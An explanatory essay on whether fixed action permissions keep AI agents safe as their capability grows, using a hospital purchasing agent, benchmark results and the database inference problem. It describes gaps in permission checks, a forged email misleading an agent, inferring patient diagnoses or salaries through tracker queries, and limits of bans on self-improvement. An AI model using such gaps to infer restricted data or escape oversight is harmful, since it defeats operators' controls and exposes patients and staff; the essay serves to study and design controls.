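# Action permissions and the capability an AI gains by reasoning and learning

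## What do action permissions on an AI system control?

An action permission is a rule that allows or refuses an external act by a computer program, such as writing a file, sending a message or making a payment. Companies that run AI agents, which are language models with tools for operating other software, use these rules to limit what the agents can do. The rules are usually written as an allowlist, in which the operator lists the acts the agent may take and all others are blocked. An allowlist does not determine how much the agent understands or how well it plans. Those are part of its capability, meaning what it can achieve with its knowledge and skill, which can change while the list stays the same.

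People in AI safety have long worried that a fixed list may not keep a system safe after such a change, and the worry has recently become a practical one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026, in public repositories for one connection standard. A growing share of those tools act on other systems.

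For example, a hospital might run a purchasing agent that is permitted only to read stock levels and catalogues, email approved suppliers, and place orders under 500 dollars. The agent cannot open patient records or add a supplier to the approved list.

### One cycle of an agent

A language model on its own turns text into more text. A surrounding program, often called the harness, makes it an agent by sending it text and carrying out the actions it requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and calls the model again, repeating until the model gives a final answer. One user instruction can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

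Suppose a ward manager asks the purchasing agent to restock nitrile gloves.

| Step | In the purchasing agent | Does the allowlist apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The harness assembles the context | The manager's instruction, descriptions of the tools, results of earlier calls | No |
| The model reasons | At the present rate the gloves run out in nine days; one supplier's larger box costs less per glove | No |
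| The model requests a tool call | An order for 40 boxes at 460 dollars | Yes |
| The permission check allows or refuses the call | The supplier is on the approved list and the total is under 500 dollars, so the order goes out | This is where it applies |
| The result returns to the context | A confirmation with a delivery date joins the text for the next cycle | No |

The permission check is the software that receives each requested act before it happens. In Anthropic's kit for building agents, the check begins when the model requests a tool (the third row of the table). The rules for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can allow an act, ask a person about it, or deny it. The software checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. Anthropic stresses that the software, not the model, enforces these rules. Instructions in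 the prompt influence what the model attempts but don't change what the software allows.

That separation is most of the appeal. If a forged email persuades the model that a new supplier is trustworthy, the resulting order still fails, because the supplier's name is missing from a list that the model cannot edit. Codex also describes the permissions in the prompt, presumably so that the model makes fewer requests that will be refused, but the description does not enforce them. A check covers only the calls that pass through it. Bolin cautions that the sandbox in Codex, a confined environment for running commands, applies only to the command-line tool that Codex itself supplies, and that tools from other providers have to enforce their own limits.

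An action is "external" here if it is a tool invocation, which Surapani and colleagues define as any request from a model that makes some system outside the model's own inference read, compute, send or change information. Reading a stock level is therefore external, even though it changes nothing. If an agent sends its stock figures to a spreadsheet tool for a forecast, the request goes through the permission check, but if the model does the same arithmetic in its reasoning, there is no request to check.

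A simple check compares the tool's name and arguments with the rules. More elaborate checks consider who asked for the task, how much that person delegated, and where the text that prompted the request came from. Some systems surveyed in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) also keep a history of earlier calls. The hospital would want that history because a 500-dollar limit on each order does not limit weekly spending. Surapani and colleagues name the lack of limits on accumulated acts as one of two main gaps in existing designs. All these checks use information about requests and their circumstances, and they do not measure how well the model understands the market for gloves.

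### Allowlists, least privilege and object capabilities

The principles behind the hospital's list are much older than language models. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* collected eight of them for computers that many people share. One is to base access on permission rather than exclusion, as an allowlist does, because this makes mistakes easier to notice. If a designer forgets to list an act that a program needs, the program stops working and somebody complains. But an act missing from a list of forbidden acts stays allowed, and normal use may never reveal the mistake.

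Least privilege is the principle that every program and every user should hold only "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder defend it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit if someone misuses a privilege. Least privilege depends on another principle, complete mediation, which requires a check on every access to every object.

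With an ordinary program, "the job" is definite enough, because the programmer has already written down the steps. An agent chooses its steps as it goes. Zhou and Zhang point out that different routes to the same goal can need different permissions, and that permission for one route need not cover another. The purchasing agent could compare glove prices by reading catalogues, or it could email suppliers for quotes, which tells outsiders what the hospital is short of. The least set of privileges depends on a plan that does not exist yet when the hospital writes the list. So the four permissions are a guess at a reasonable range of plans, and there will be some slack in them. (A permission is also narrower than authority, which takes in the effects a program can bring about through other programs and people.)

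Operators can store the same permissions in two ways. The hospital's ordering system might keep a list of who may place orders and look the agent up each time. Or it might issue the agent a token that identifies the ordering account and lets the holder use it. The token is an object capability, which is an unforgeable reference that names an object and grants access to it. Designers of shared computers worked out the idea in the mid-1960s. They gave each computation a list of these references. Each reference pointed to an object, such as a stretch of memory, and recorded whether the computation could read, write or execute it. Saltzer and Schroeder compare the reference to a ticket, which is enough to prove that whoever presents it may enter.

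Security engineers call a token that grants access a "capability", but the word has a different meaning in AI. A purchasing agent may hold a token for the ordering account and be bad at buying gloves, or understand procurement very well and hold no token. Issuing a token changes which resources the agent may use, while training changes what it can achieve with them. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, stresses a related distinction: an agent can be able to take an action, and have legitimate access to the resources for it, in circumstances that no longer justify letting it proceed.

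### The ban on self-improvement

The worry that an AI's capability could grow while its permissions stay fixed comes from thinking about systems far more general than a purchasing agent. *Task-directed AGI*, an entry by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that follows a series of human orders, each limited in scope. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a genie, in contrast to a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals in the world on its own initiative.

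Yudkowsky gives several reasons why the genie might be easier to make safe. It can question its users before and during a task. It needs a safe description of only one job, such as curing cancer without killing the patients, rather than of everything people value. The job also ends after a bounded amount of effort in a bounded region of space and time, provided the system does not rate the outcome higher the more effort it spends. An agent that wanted ever greater certainty that the gloves were in stock, for example, could always find more to do. Even with these advantages, Yudkowsky describes the gain as a step from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". A genie also exposes the people who give it orders to a constant temptation to misuse it.

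A task-directed AGI could also, in principle, stay at the level of capability its tasks require, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* proposes a limited design of this kind. The AI would run algorithms that people understand, on a very large computing cluster if necessary, without extensive self-modification, while its builders continuously watched its processes and the problems it was working on. This would make several hard problems much simpler. Engineers would have less need to prove that safety properties survive when the system rewrites itself, and they could more easily work out what its internal representations stand for and keep its dangerous abilities limited. However, the builders would give up any gains from self-improvement, and nobody knows whether such a system could reach a decisive level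 of capability before its rivals.

Self-modification is hard to define precisely enough to forbid, as Arbital concedes with the example of the calculator. People cannot modify their own brain functions, but they wanted to do arithmetic differently from the way their brains do it, so they built calculators from the materials around them. An AI forbidden to modify its own code could do something similar with whatever materials it has, and its supervisors might not catch every case.

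One critic in the discussion beneath the entry sees no meaningful difference between "self-modification" and AI systems doing AI design, which engineers already do with powerful computational tools. This critic adds that if an AI builds new AIs against its operators' wishes, they have already lost control and the ban is too late to help. Another commenter asks how to classify an agent that starts with one set of features for interpreting data and gradually trains itself to use better ones. A defender of the category grants that a neural network can be described as "improving itself" under gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights to reduce its errors, but replies that this does not change the algorithm so much that people lose track of what is going on. That is a sensible answer, but it redefines the ban to cover changes that people can no longer follow, and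 a list of prohibited operations can't specify where those changes begin.

It is hard to restrict how an agent learns on the job. Shajari points to research systems that refine their own prompts, skills and memory while in use. If the purchasing agent could store files, it might save a note that one supplier ships late in August, or write a short script that forecasts glove use. A ban on changes to the model's weights would allow both, and a ban broad enough to cover them would rule out much of what the hospital wants from an agent. Capping particular skills is no easier because, as Yudkowsky observes in *Limited AGI*, a general system has no separate module for each skill.

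Action permissions seem simpler than limits on self-improvement because nobody has to define what counts as self-improvement. The check blocks an order for 640 dollars whether last year's model or this year's placed it, and whatever note, script or reasoning led to it. The hospital's auditor can read the list of permissions and test it with sample requests. The check works just as well on a model nobody understands, whereas the known-algorithm proposal depends on people understanding the model's internal workings. These advantages don't by themselves show that the system can be allowed to learn anything as long as the permissions are enforced.

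### The argument

The case against that conclusion has no standard statement, so the argument below draws on writing about task-directed AGI, access-control theory and recent work on agents.

1. Action permissions range over external acts.
2. A system's capability can grow without any new external act.
3. Greater capability changes what the permitted acts achieve.
4. So a fixed set of permissions does not fix the risk that the system poses.

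The first premise follows from where the permission check occurs in the cycle. An operator can extend the check a little. Saving the note about August deliveries is a file write, so the hospital could require permission for it and refuse. The check would still not cover what the model works out within a single round of reasoning.

Shajari supports the second premise most directly, observing that an agent's capability and behaviour can change with experience while its identity and standing credentials stay the same. Internal growth here means a rise in capability through reasoning, learning, memory or changed weights, with permissions unchanged. Shajari's paper proposes a design and tests it on simulated trading, so it is better evidence that engineers take the problem seriously than of how large the problem is. Under that design, a significant change through learning is a reason to re-examine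 what the agent may do, which amounts to giving up on a fixed set of permissions.

The third premise is an empirical claim, and it probably holds much more for some permissions than for others. An agent that queries the stock level gets the same number however clever it is. But permission to send email covers a clumsy request for a discount, a skilful one that succeeds, and a message that talks a supplier into something the hospital never authorised.

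The strength of the conclusion depends on the word "fix". Permissions can still be useful, and greater capability does not necessarily raise risk, since a more capable agent will also order the wrong gloves less often. A defender of least privilege can accept all three premises without worrying if the operator has restricted the permitted actions so tightly that even the best-informed use of them could do only tolerable harm. That seems achievable for the purchasing agent, at least once someone caps the weekly total. It is much less obviously achievable for the tasks that would make anyone want a task-directed AGI.

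## How does a system gain capability without gaining a permission?

Current AI agents can gain capability internally in five main ways. An agent can reason for longer before it acts, learn from the results of its own tool calls, or keep notes from one job to the next. Its developer can also update its weights, and its operator can swap in a stronger model. The hospital's purchasing agent would have the same permissions after any of these changes. The changes differ in how much they cost, how much of each passes through the permission check, and how easily the operator can reverse them.

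People make some of these changes and the agent makes others, so internal growth doesn't require an AI that sets out to improve itself. For example, hospital staff might decide how long the agent may reason, while the agent decides what to write in its notes.

### Longer reasoning

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With more tokens, a model can try more approaches to a problem, check its arithmetic and drop a bad plan before it requests an action. This takes more computing time and costs the operator more money, but it doesn't change the model's weights.

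AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared agents' success on a set of hacking exercises at different token budgets. Success rose steadily as the budget grew. The agents solved around 8% of the tasks only once they had 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks took up to 50 million. On software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. If the hospital tests its agent on a small budget to decide what to permit, then later raises the budget, the agent will be more capable when it places orders than it was when it passed the test.

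Each further gain of the same size takes more tokens than the last. AISI found that the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points. If going from 1 million tokens to 2 million adds three points, going from 32 million to 64 million also adds about three. AISI cautions that its samples were too small to estimate the true success rates precisely, and that its curves could shift with more data.

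In some fields the gains stop early. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that every model levelled off within the standard budget on HealthBench, a set of medical tasks. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most where an agent can verify its own work, for instance by running code, and helps little where feedback is missing or late. The purchasing agent would probably fall in between, because it can check that an order adds up but won't learn for weeks whether its forecast of glove use was right.

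AISI's budgets also cover more than reasoning, because they count all the tokens in an attempt, including those an agent uses to call tools and read the results. A larger budget therefore allows more tool calls as well as more reasoning. A permission check would receive each of those calls, but it receives nothing while the model is only reasoning, though it might record a longer gap between two requests. The operator can reverse the change at once by lowering the budget, but any conclusions the model has already written into its context stay there until somebody clears it.

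### Learning from tool results

A model can learn how an unfamiliar system behaves from the results of its tool calls, with no change to its weights. After a dozen order confirmations, for example, the purchasing agent could notice that one supplier always delivers late.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests for AI, designed a benchmark around this kind of learning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small puzzle games, most of which the foundation keeps private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and gets no explanation of the rules or the goal. Each game allows some subset of seven kinds of move: five keys, an undo, and the selection of a cell. A player therefore has at most 4,102 distinct moves on any turn. Reasoning and tool calls inside the model don't count as moves, so the games work like a very short allowlist with no restriction on thinking.

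People can complete every game in the set without training. The score compares the number of moves an AI needs on each level with a human baseline and squares the ratio, so an AI that takes twice as many moves as the baseline earns a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more.

When ARC Prize released the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Seeing the results of their moves was not enough for models to learn from them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes models that noticed which move had caused a change but failed to infer a general rule. Others mistook the game for another in their training data, or beat a level without learning anything they could use on the next.

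Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did far better. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores on the same private games, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and compacts long conversations by replacing older material with a summary.

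OpenAI had already argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that these two features matter, using the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. It reported that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves with brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI ran this test itself and had an interest in the result.

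For Astra, ARC Prize did the testing, and it published results for six settings of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (thousands of dollars) | Cost, Provider Adapter (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 50 | 23 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38 | 21 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48 | 19 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 41 | 19 |
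| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37 | 18 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26 | 17 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, 62.7% at maximum and 99.9% at high, but the gap is still always at least 35.9 points when effort is equal. The permitted moves appear to have been the same, because ARC Prize treats the available moves as part of each game and doesn't give models extra tools unless it says so.

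The budgets are harder to compare. ARC Prize's testing policy limits a run to $10,000, but every Astra run cost more than $17,000, so that limit can't have applied. Runs with the Provider Adapter cost less at every setting. On the games Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens in total. More computing therefore can't explain the higher scores.

Whether both harnesses had the same budget of moves is less certain. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a rule that stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of moves on a level, and ARC Prize's account of the Astra runs doesn't mention the rule. The paper calls the rule's effect on scores negligible, because a level that takes five times as many moves earns only 4% of the credit. But the levels come in sequence, and in a game with five levels the last two carry 60% of the weight. An agent stopped on level three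 can't reach them, so the rule could lower its score by much more than 4%. If ARC Prize applied the rule with only one harness, some of the gap would come from that difference. It seems more likely that the rule was the same for both. In that case the comparison is fair, and the same model with the same budget of moves achieved much more when it could build on its earlier thinking.

Comparing one model's scores across the harnesses shows what a change in memory does to it. ARC Prize has defended its plain harness on the grounds that scores are comparable between companies only if no company uses its own settings, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. That is a good objection to using different harnesses to decide whose model is best, but it doesn't apply to comparisons of one model with itself.

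It is less clear which feature of the Provider Adapter causes the gain. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than it scored with the Standard harness at maximum effort. With effort set to none, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so compaction or some other difference between the harnesses may explain much of the gain.

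The Standard scores also show the effect of longer reasoning more clearly than AISI's token budgets do. From low effort to maximum, the score rises from 17.5% to 62.7% while the cost falls by about a third, presumably because an agent that plans better finishes in fewer turns. Yet Astra did worse with low effort than with none. ARC Prize ran each setting only once, so chance may explain some of that dip, but the result at least suggests that a little more reasoning doesn't always help.

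In ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness*, each reply from the model contains one move, such as "ACTION6" with two coordinates between 0 and 63, and this move is what would reach a permission check. The model's picture of the game appears in its notes, where Astra invented a compact shorthand for the positions of objects and the order of its planned moves. As the model learns, it needs fewer moves. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. A hospital auditor who counted requests would therefore see less activity from an agent that learned quickly.

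This kind of learning uses up space in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can read at once. It is easy to reverse, since clearing the context removes what the model has learned. It is unclear how well the result carries over to real work, because the games follow fixed rules and have definite endings, as ARC Prize stresses, whereas a supplier may change its prices because of what the agent asked.

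### Notes, memories and skills kept between jobs

What an agent learns in its context disappears when the job ends, unless the agent or its harness saves it. The agent might save a plain note, a record of an earlier job, or a script that worked. Engineers often call a collection of such scripts a skill library. Storing this material costs little, but the agent uses tokens each time it reads it.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is one product moving from temporary context towards lasting memory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an experimental feature that lets the model keep notes when its context window fills up, and search earlier windows for anything the notes left out. OpenAI introduced it because repeated summaries lose details, such as why a particular fix failed. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that first place among the papers in the ARC Prize competition went to a similar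 approach, which gives a model a complete history of what it saw and did and lets it search that history with code.

Saved scripts can be more useful than saved notes. ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, an outside team's harness that includes a sandbox for running code. In a maze game with guards, Astra began with a script for finding its way, then wrote others for combat, for predicting where the patrols would go, and for comparing those predictions with what happened. ARC Prize saw no sign that Astra tried to break out of the sandbox. But running code is an external act that the operator had to permit, so this is not a clean case of capability growing under fixed permissions. The purchasing agent has no permission to run code, but it could still save a written method for forecasting glove use if its harness kept notes.

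Stored methods often fail outside the situation that produced them. ARC Prize released a harness as an extreme demonstration of this. It replays recorded human moves and scores 100% on every public game, but it would have nothing to replay on a new game. A more sophisticated harness from Duke University contained strategies that people had developed on a few of the games. It raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the model scored 0% on another game with or without the harness. People wrote those strategies, but an agent's own notes could be just as narrow.

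The same problem makes some of the largest claims about harnesses hard to judge. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 99.95% that Claude Opus 5 scored in the company's own harness with the model's official score of 30.16%. ARC Prize takes its official scores from private games. An outside developer would presumably have used the public ones, so the two scores may come from different tests.

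A wrong memory can leave an agent worse off than no memory. In its analysis of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, ARC Prize looked for the points where a model "locked onto a wrong idea and couldn't let go". That error ends with the game unless the agent saves the idea, in which case it starts the next job with the same mistake. After one late delivery in August, the purchasing agent might record that the supplier with the cheapest gloves is unreliable and avoid it for years. The hospital would then pay too much for gloves, even though none of the agent's orders was forbidden.

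When an agent saves a note through a file tool, the permission check can allow or refuse the request, but when the harness saves the conversation automatically, there is no request to check. The operator also can't read some memories. ARC Prize ran the test but could not see the private reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserved. An operator in this position can delete a memory but can't inspect it first. Deleting it removes the lesson if no copies exist, but doesn't cancel orders the agent has already placed because of that lesson.

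### Changes to the weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold most of what the model has learned. Changing them takes training data and a lot of computing, so a developer usually changes them between versions. Some systems also change their weights during use through test-time training, in which the system trains on the examples in a new problem just before it answers.

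The earlier ARC competitions show how much test-time training can add. Each puzzle in the original 2019 benchmark gives a few pairs of coloured grids and asks for the rule that turns one grid into the other. The winning program of 2020 searched through combinations of handwritten operations and solved about 20% of the private puzzles. In 2024, an entry using test-time training reached 53.5%. Other techniques had also improved in those four years, so the weight updates can't account for the whole difference. A team from NVIDIA won the 2025 competition, on a harder set of puzzles, with 24%. The team combined test-time training with artificial examples, and its model had only 4 billion parameters, small by current standards. In all these contests, the only external action that mattered was submitting an answer grid.

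A model can also produce its own training material. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a loop in which a model invents new puzzles of a familiar type, potentially millions of them, solves them, checks the solutions with a reliable program, and then trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers. ARC Prize suspects that something like this has happened with its older benchmarks, whether or not the developers intended it. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's numbering of colours, although the prompt didn't include it.

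This sort of training may improve a model only on problems close to the ones it practised. The paper argues that reasoning models automate a field only if they already know enough about it and can get exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Astra's later scores on private games suggest this claim is too strong, unless OpenAI trained it on many similar games. But feedback does matter, because a model that trains on its own work without a reliable way to check its answers will also train on its own mistakes. The purchasing agent would have this problem, since no program can certify that an order was wise. Past training can also mislead models, as when some mistook one of the new games for one they already knew.

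Retraining a model doesn't trigger a check on tool calls unless the agent starts the training itself through a tool. A developer can undo an update by restoring a saved copy of the old weights, but this also discards everything else the model has learned since. Removing one lesson while keeping the rest is much harder because a general system has no separate module for each skill. Yudkowsky was doubtful about capping particular skills for the same reason.

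### A stronger model behind the same allowlist

Operators of AI agents often replace the underlying model, which may require changing only one line of a configuration file. If a hospital moves its purchasing agent to a more capable model, the agent keeps the same name, the same token for the ordering account and the same spending limit.

With the Standard harness, the scores of OpenAI's models on the same kind of game rose within a few months from 0.43% (GPT-5.5) to 7.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and then 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra). Many news reports, including TNW's by its own admission, compared Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% that Astra scored using a different harness with better memory. Part of that difference is due to the better memory, not the new model.

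Models have also improved on more practical tasks. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they went from completing fewer than 5% of hour-long software tasks in late 2023 to more than 40%. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes in 50% of attempts. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated this at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later revised its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. It estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), however, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with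 its current set of tasks, so this estimate shows only that the model has reached the limit of the test.

AISI's tests on hacking tasks help separate the effect of a stronger model from that of longer reasoning, because every model had the same budget of 2.5 million tokens. AISI measured the length of task that models completed with 80% reliability. This length was doubling about twice as fast as AISI had estimated in November 2025, when it put the doubling time at eight months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than the new trend. Here too, the tasks are becoming too short to measure the strongest models. The longest takes a person 12 hours, and both models succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks, so AISI can't yet say whether progress has sped up or these two models are exceptional.

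None of these tests measures skill at buying gloves, and a model that is much better at hacking may be only slightly better at procurement. Still, the hospital can learn little about the new model from a test of the old one. The permission check does not detect the change of model either, because the new model's requests arrive under the same identity and in the same format. The hospital would have to record the model's version separately.

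Even the version number may not reveal every change. *ARC-AGI-3* points out that a model can use its own tools behind the interface its developer sells, where customers can't see them. ARC Prize expects the best ideas from outside harnesses to end up there. It gives the example of written step-by-step reasoning, which researchers first added to GPT-3 from outside and OpenAI later built into o1. A hospital that buys access to a model may therefore get longer reasoning or better memory without changing its own software.

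The operator can go back to the previous model for as long as the supplier offers it, but reversing one route may leave the others in place. If the hospital returns to last year's model, that model will still be able to read the stored notes that this year's model wrote. The routes also interact. According to The Decoder, newer models gain more from a larger token budget than older ones do.

| Route | What changes | Main resource | What reaches the permission check | How the operator can undo it |
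|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | The number of tokens spent on a decision | Computing time | Nothing during the reasoning; perhaps a longer gap between requests | Lower the token budget |
| Learning from tool results | The text in the context | Space in the context window | The calls themselves, often fewer as the model learns | Clear the context |
| Notes, memories and skills | Stored files or records | Storage, and tokens to read it back | A file write, if the agent saves through a tool; nothing if the harness saves automatically | Delete the records and all copies |
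| Changes to the weights | The model's parameters | Training data and computing | Nothing, unless the agent starts the training through a tool | Restore the old weights, which loses everything learned since |
| A stronger model | The whole model | The price of the new model | Requests in the same format, under the same identity | Switch back, if the supplier still offers the old model |

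## Do limits on what a system may read limit what it can work out?

An operator can restrict what an agent reads as well as what it does. The hospital's purchasing agent has no permission to open patient records, but it might still work out some of what they contain.

Miller and Shapiro (2003), who advocate object capabilities, concede in *Paradigm Regained* that permissions do not limit what data a program can work out. They describe a computer system as a set of objects that hold references to one another. A program can affect an object only by sending it a message along a reference, and it can get a reference to an existing object only from something that already holds one. Two groups of objects with no references between them therefore stay separate for good. The exception is plain data, such as numbers, because access to it is "knowledge limited rather than permission limited". A program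 that can figure out which number it wants has that number, whether it is 3 or somebody's private key.

This carries some weight because Miller and Shapiro wrote the paper to show that object capabilities could enforce policies that earlier researchers had declared impossible, such as confining an untrusted program, so they had every reason to claim more. The exception doesn't depend on faulty software, since they assume that every rule works as designed. They also set aside covert channels, which are hidden routes for leaking information, such as the timing of events. Even then, the rules limit which objects a program can send messages to, but the program is free to draw any conclusions it can from the replies.

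A lack of information can also strictly limit what a system can work out. If an encryption key is 128 random bits and the only way to find it is to guess, a computer that tries a billion billion keys a second will need about five trillion years on average. A cleverer program would do no better, because a random key has no pattern to find. Cleverness helps only when the program can see data that depends on the secret. Most of a hospital's secrets are of this kind, because salaries, diagnoses and suppliers' costs all affect other data.

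### The inference problem

Since the 1970s, database researchers have studied the inference problem, the difficulty of stopping people from deducing confidential data from answers they are allowed to have. Denning (1980), in *Secure Statistical Databases with Random Sample Queries*, concludes that none of the standard protections of the time solves it, including access controls, identity checks, controls on information flow, and encryption. *Data Security*, a general survey of the field, accordingly treats inference controls as a separate kind of protection.

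Suppose the hospital's pharmacy has 12 staff. A manager may ask the payroll database for a group's total pay but not for any one person's. Total pay is 960,000 dollars for all 12 and 890,000 for the 11 who joined before this year, so the new pharmacist earns 70,000. The manager had permission for both queries and did the subtraction mentally. An agent running the same queries would do the subtraction in its reasoning, which the permission check does not cover. Denning and Schlorer (1983), in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, give the same example with the only female professor in an electrical engineering department.

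The manager can still work out the new pharmacist's pay if the database refuses totals for very small groups and for very large ones, which can leave out just one person. Suppose it refuses any total that covers fewer than three or more than nine of the 12 staff. That blocks both of the manager's earlier queries. But six of the staff work nights, and the new pharmacist works days. The manager can ask for the total pay of everyone who works nights or joined this year, which covers seven people and comes to 540,000 dollars. The total for the night staff alone is 470,000 dollars. Both groups are of a permitted size, and the difference is again the pharmacist's pay of 70,000 dollars.

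A condition such as "works nights", which pads a forbidden group until it is large enough, is called a tracker. Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker*, found that trackers almost always get around a minimum group size. The manager doesn't need to know which shift the new pharmacist works. Adding the totals for "nights or new" and "days or new", then subtracting the total for everyone (nights plus days), gives the new pharmacist's own total either way.

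The database could also keep a history of queries and refuse any new one that overlaps too much with an earlier one. According to Denning, nobody knew an efficient way to do this, because the database might have to compare each new query with all the previous ones. Denning adds that a patient questioner could still solve a system of equations built from queries with small overlaps. Denning and Schlorer note that proving a set of published tables can never disclose a given figure exactly is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that solves every case in reasonable time as the tables grow.

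Arithmetic is only one way to infer restricted data from permitted data. *Inference Detection in Database Systems* describes software that audits queries and their results for five types of inference, without attempting to detect every possible inference. One type relies on regularities in the data. For example, a junior clerk's job title may well determine their salary, even though a vice-president's doesn't, and in that case anyone who can read the titles can work out the clerks' pay. Farkas and Jajodia (2002), in *The Inference Problem*, surveyed research on controlling such inferences. Woodall and Brereton (2010), in *A systematic literature review of inference strategies*, counted 127 ways of making them in 63 publications, a figure that leaves out any method nobody had thought of or published.

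The purchasing agent could make an inference of this kind from stock levels alone. Suppose a ward that has never used phenylalanine-free infant formula starts taking a tin from stock every few days. Hospitals give this formula to babies with phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder of metabolism. An agent that connects the formula to the disorder could infer the diagnosis without opening a patient record, while a weaker agent with the same permissions would detect only that a product is running low.

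### Noise and differential privacy

A database can give inexact answers instead of refusing queries. Early versions of this were easy to defeat. If the database adds fresh random noise that averages zero to each answer, someone can ask the same question many times and take the mean. Asking a hundred times reduces a typical error of 10,000 dollars to about 1,000.

Denning proposed computing each answer from a random sample of the records in the group, with the wording of the query determining the sample, so that repeating a query returns the same answer. This loses little accuracy for large groups. If the database includes each record in the sample with a probability of 15 in 16, the typical error in a frequency is below 1% for groups of more than 667 people. But a questioner can word one query in many ways, each of which draws a new sample, and no practical method recognises all the equivalent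 wordings. The questioner can therefore still average out the sampling error, though this takes more effort.

These defences had no general measure of how much each answer gives away, valid for any method of combining the answers. In 2006 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith published one, now known as differential privacy. It applies to a procedure M that takes a database and returns an answer with some randomness in it. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible answers,

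Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The operator chooses ε (epsilon). When it is small, every answer is almost equally likely whichever of the two records the person has.

Suppose the manager knows what the other 11 staff earn and thinks the new pharmacist is equally likely to earn $70,000 or $90,000. By Bayes' rule, an answer multiplies the odds of the two salaries by the ratio of its probabilities under each, and the definition limits this ratio to e^ε. With ε at 0.1, the ratio is at most about 1.105, so the manager's belief in either salary can rise from 0.5 to at most 1.105/2.105, or about 0.525.

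This bound holds for a reasoner of any power. Suppose someone feeds M's answer into a further calculation f, however elaborate, that doesn't consult the database again. The result of f falls in a set T exactly when M's answer is one that f maps into T. The definition already covers the set of such answers, so the result of f obeys the same inequality. Trackers, averaging and methods that nobody has invented yet are all calculations of this sort. An operator who relies on differential privacy is therefore in a much better position than one who has only left the payroll records off an allowlist, because they don't have to predict how capable next year's model will be.

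However, the protection wears away as the answers accumulate. Under basic composition, the simplest rule for combining them, the epsilons add up.

| Queries at epsilon 0.1 | Total epsilon | Highest possible belief, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.525 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.881 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.993 |

These are upper limits, and a real questioner may learn much less. More refined accounting gives lower totals for long series of queries, but the total still grows. The operator therefore has to set a budget and stop answering when the questioner has used it up. A permission check could enforce this budget if it kept a history of earlier requests.

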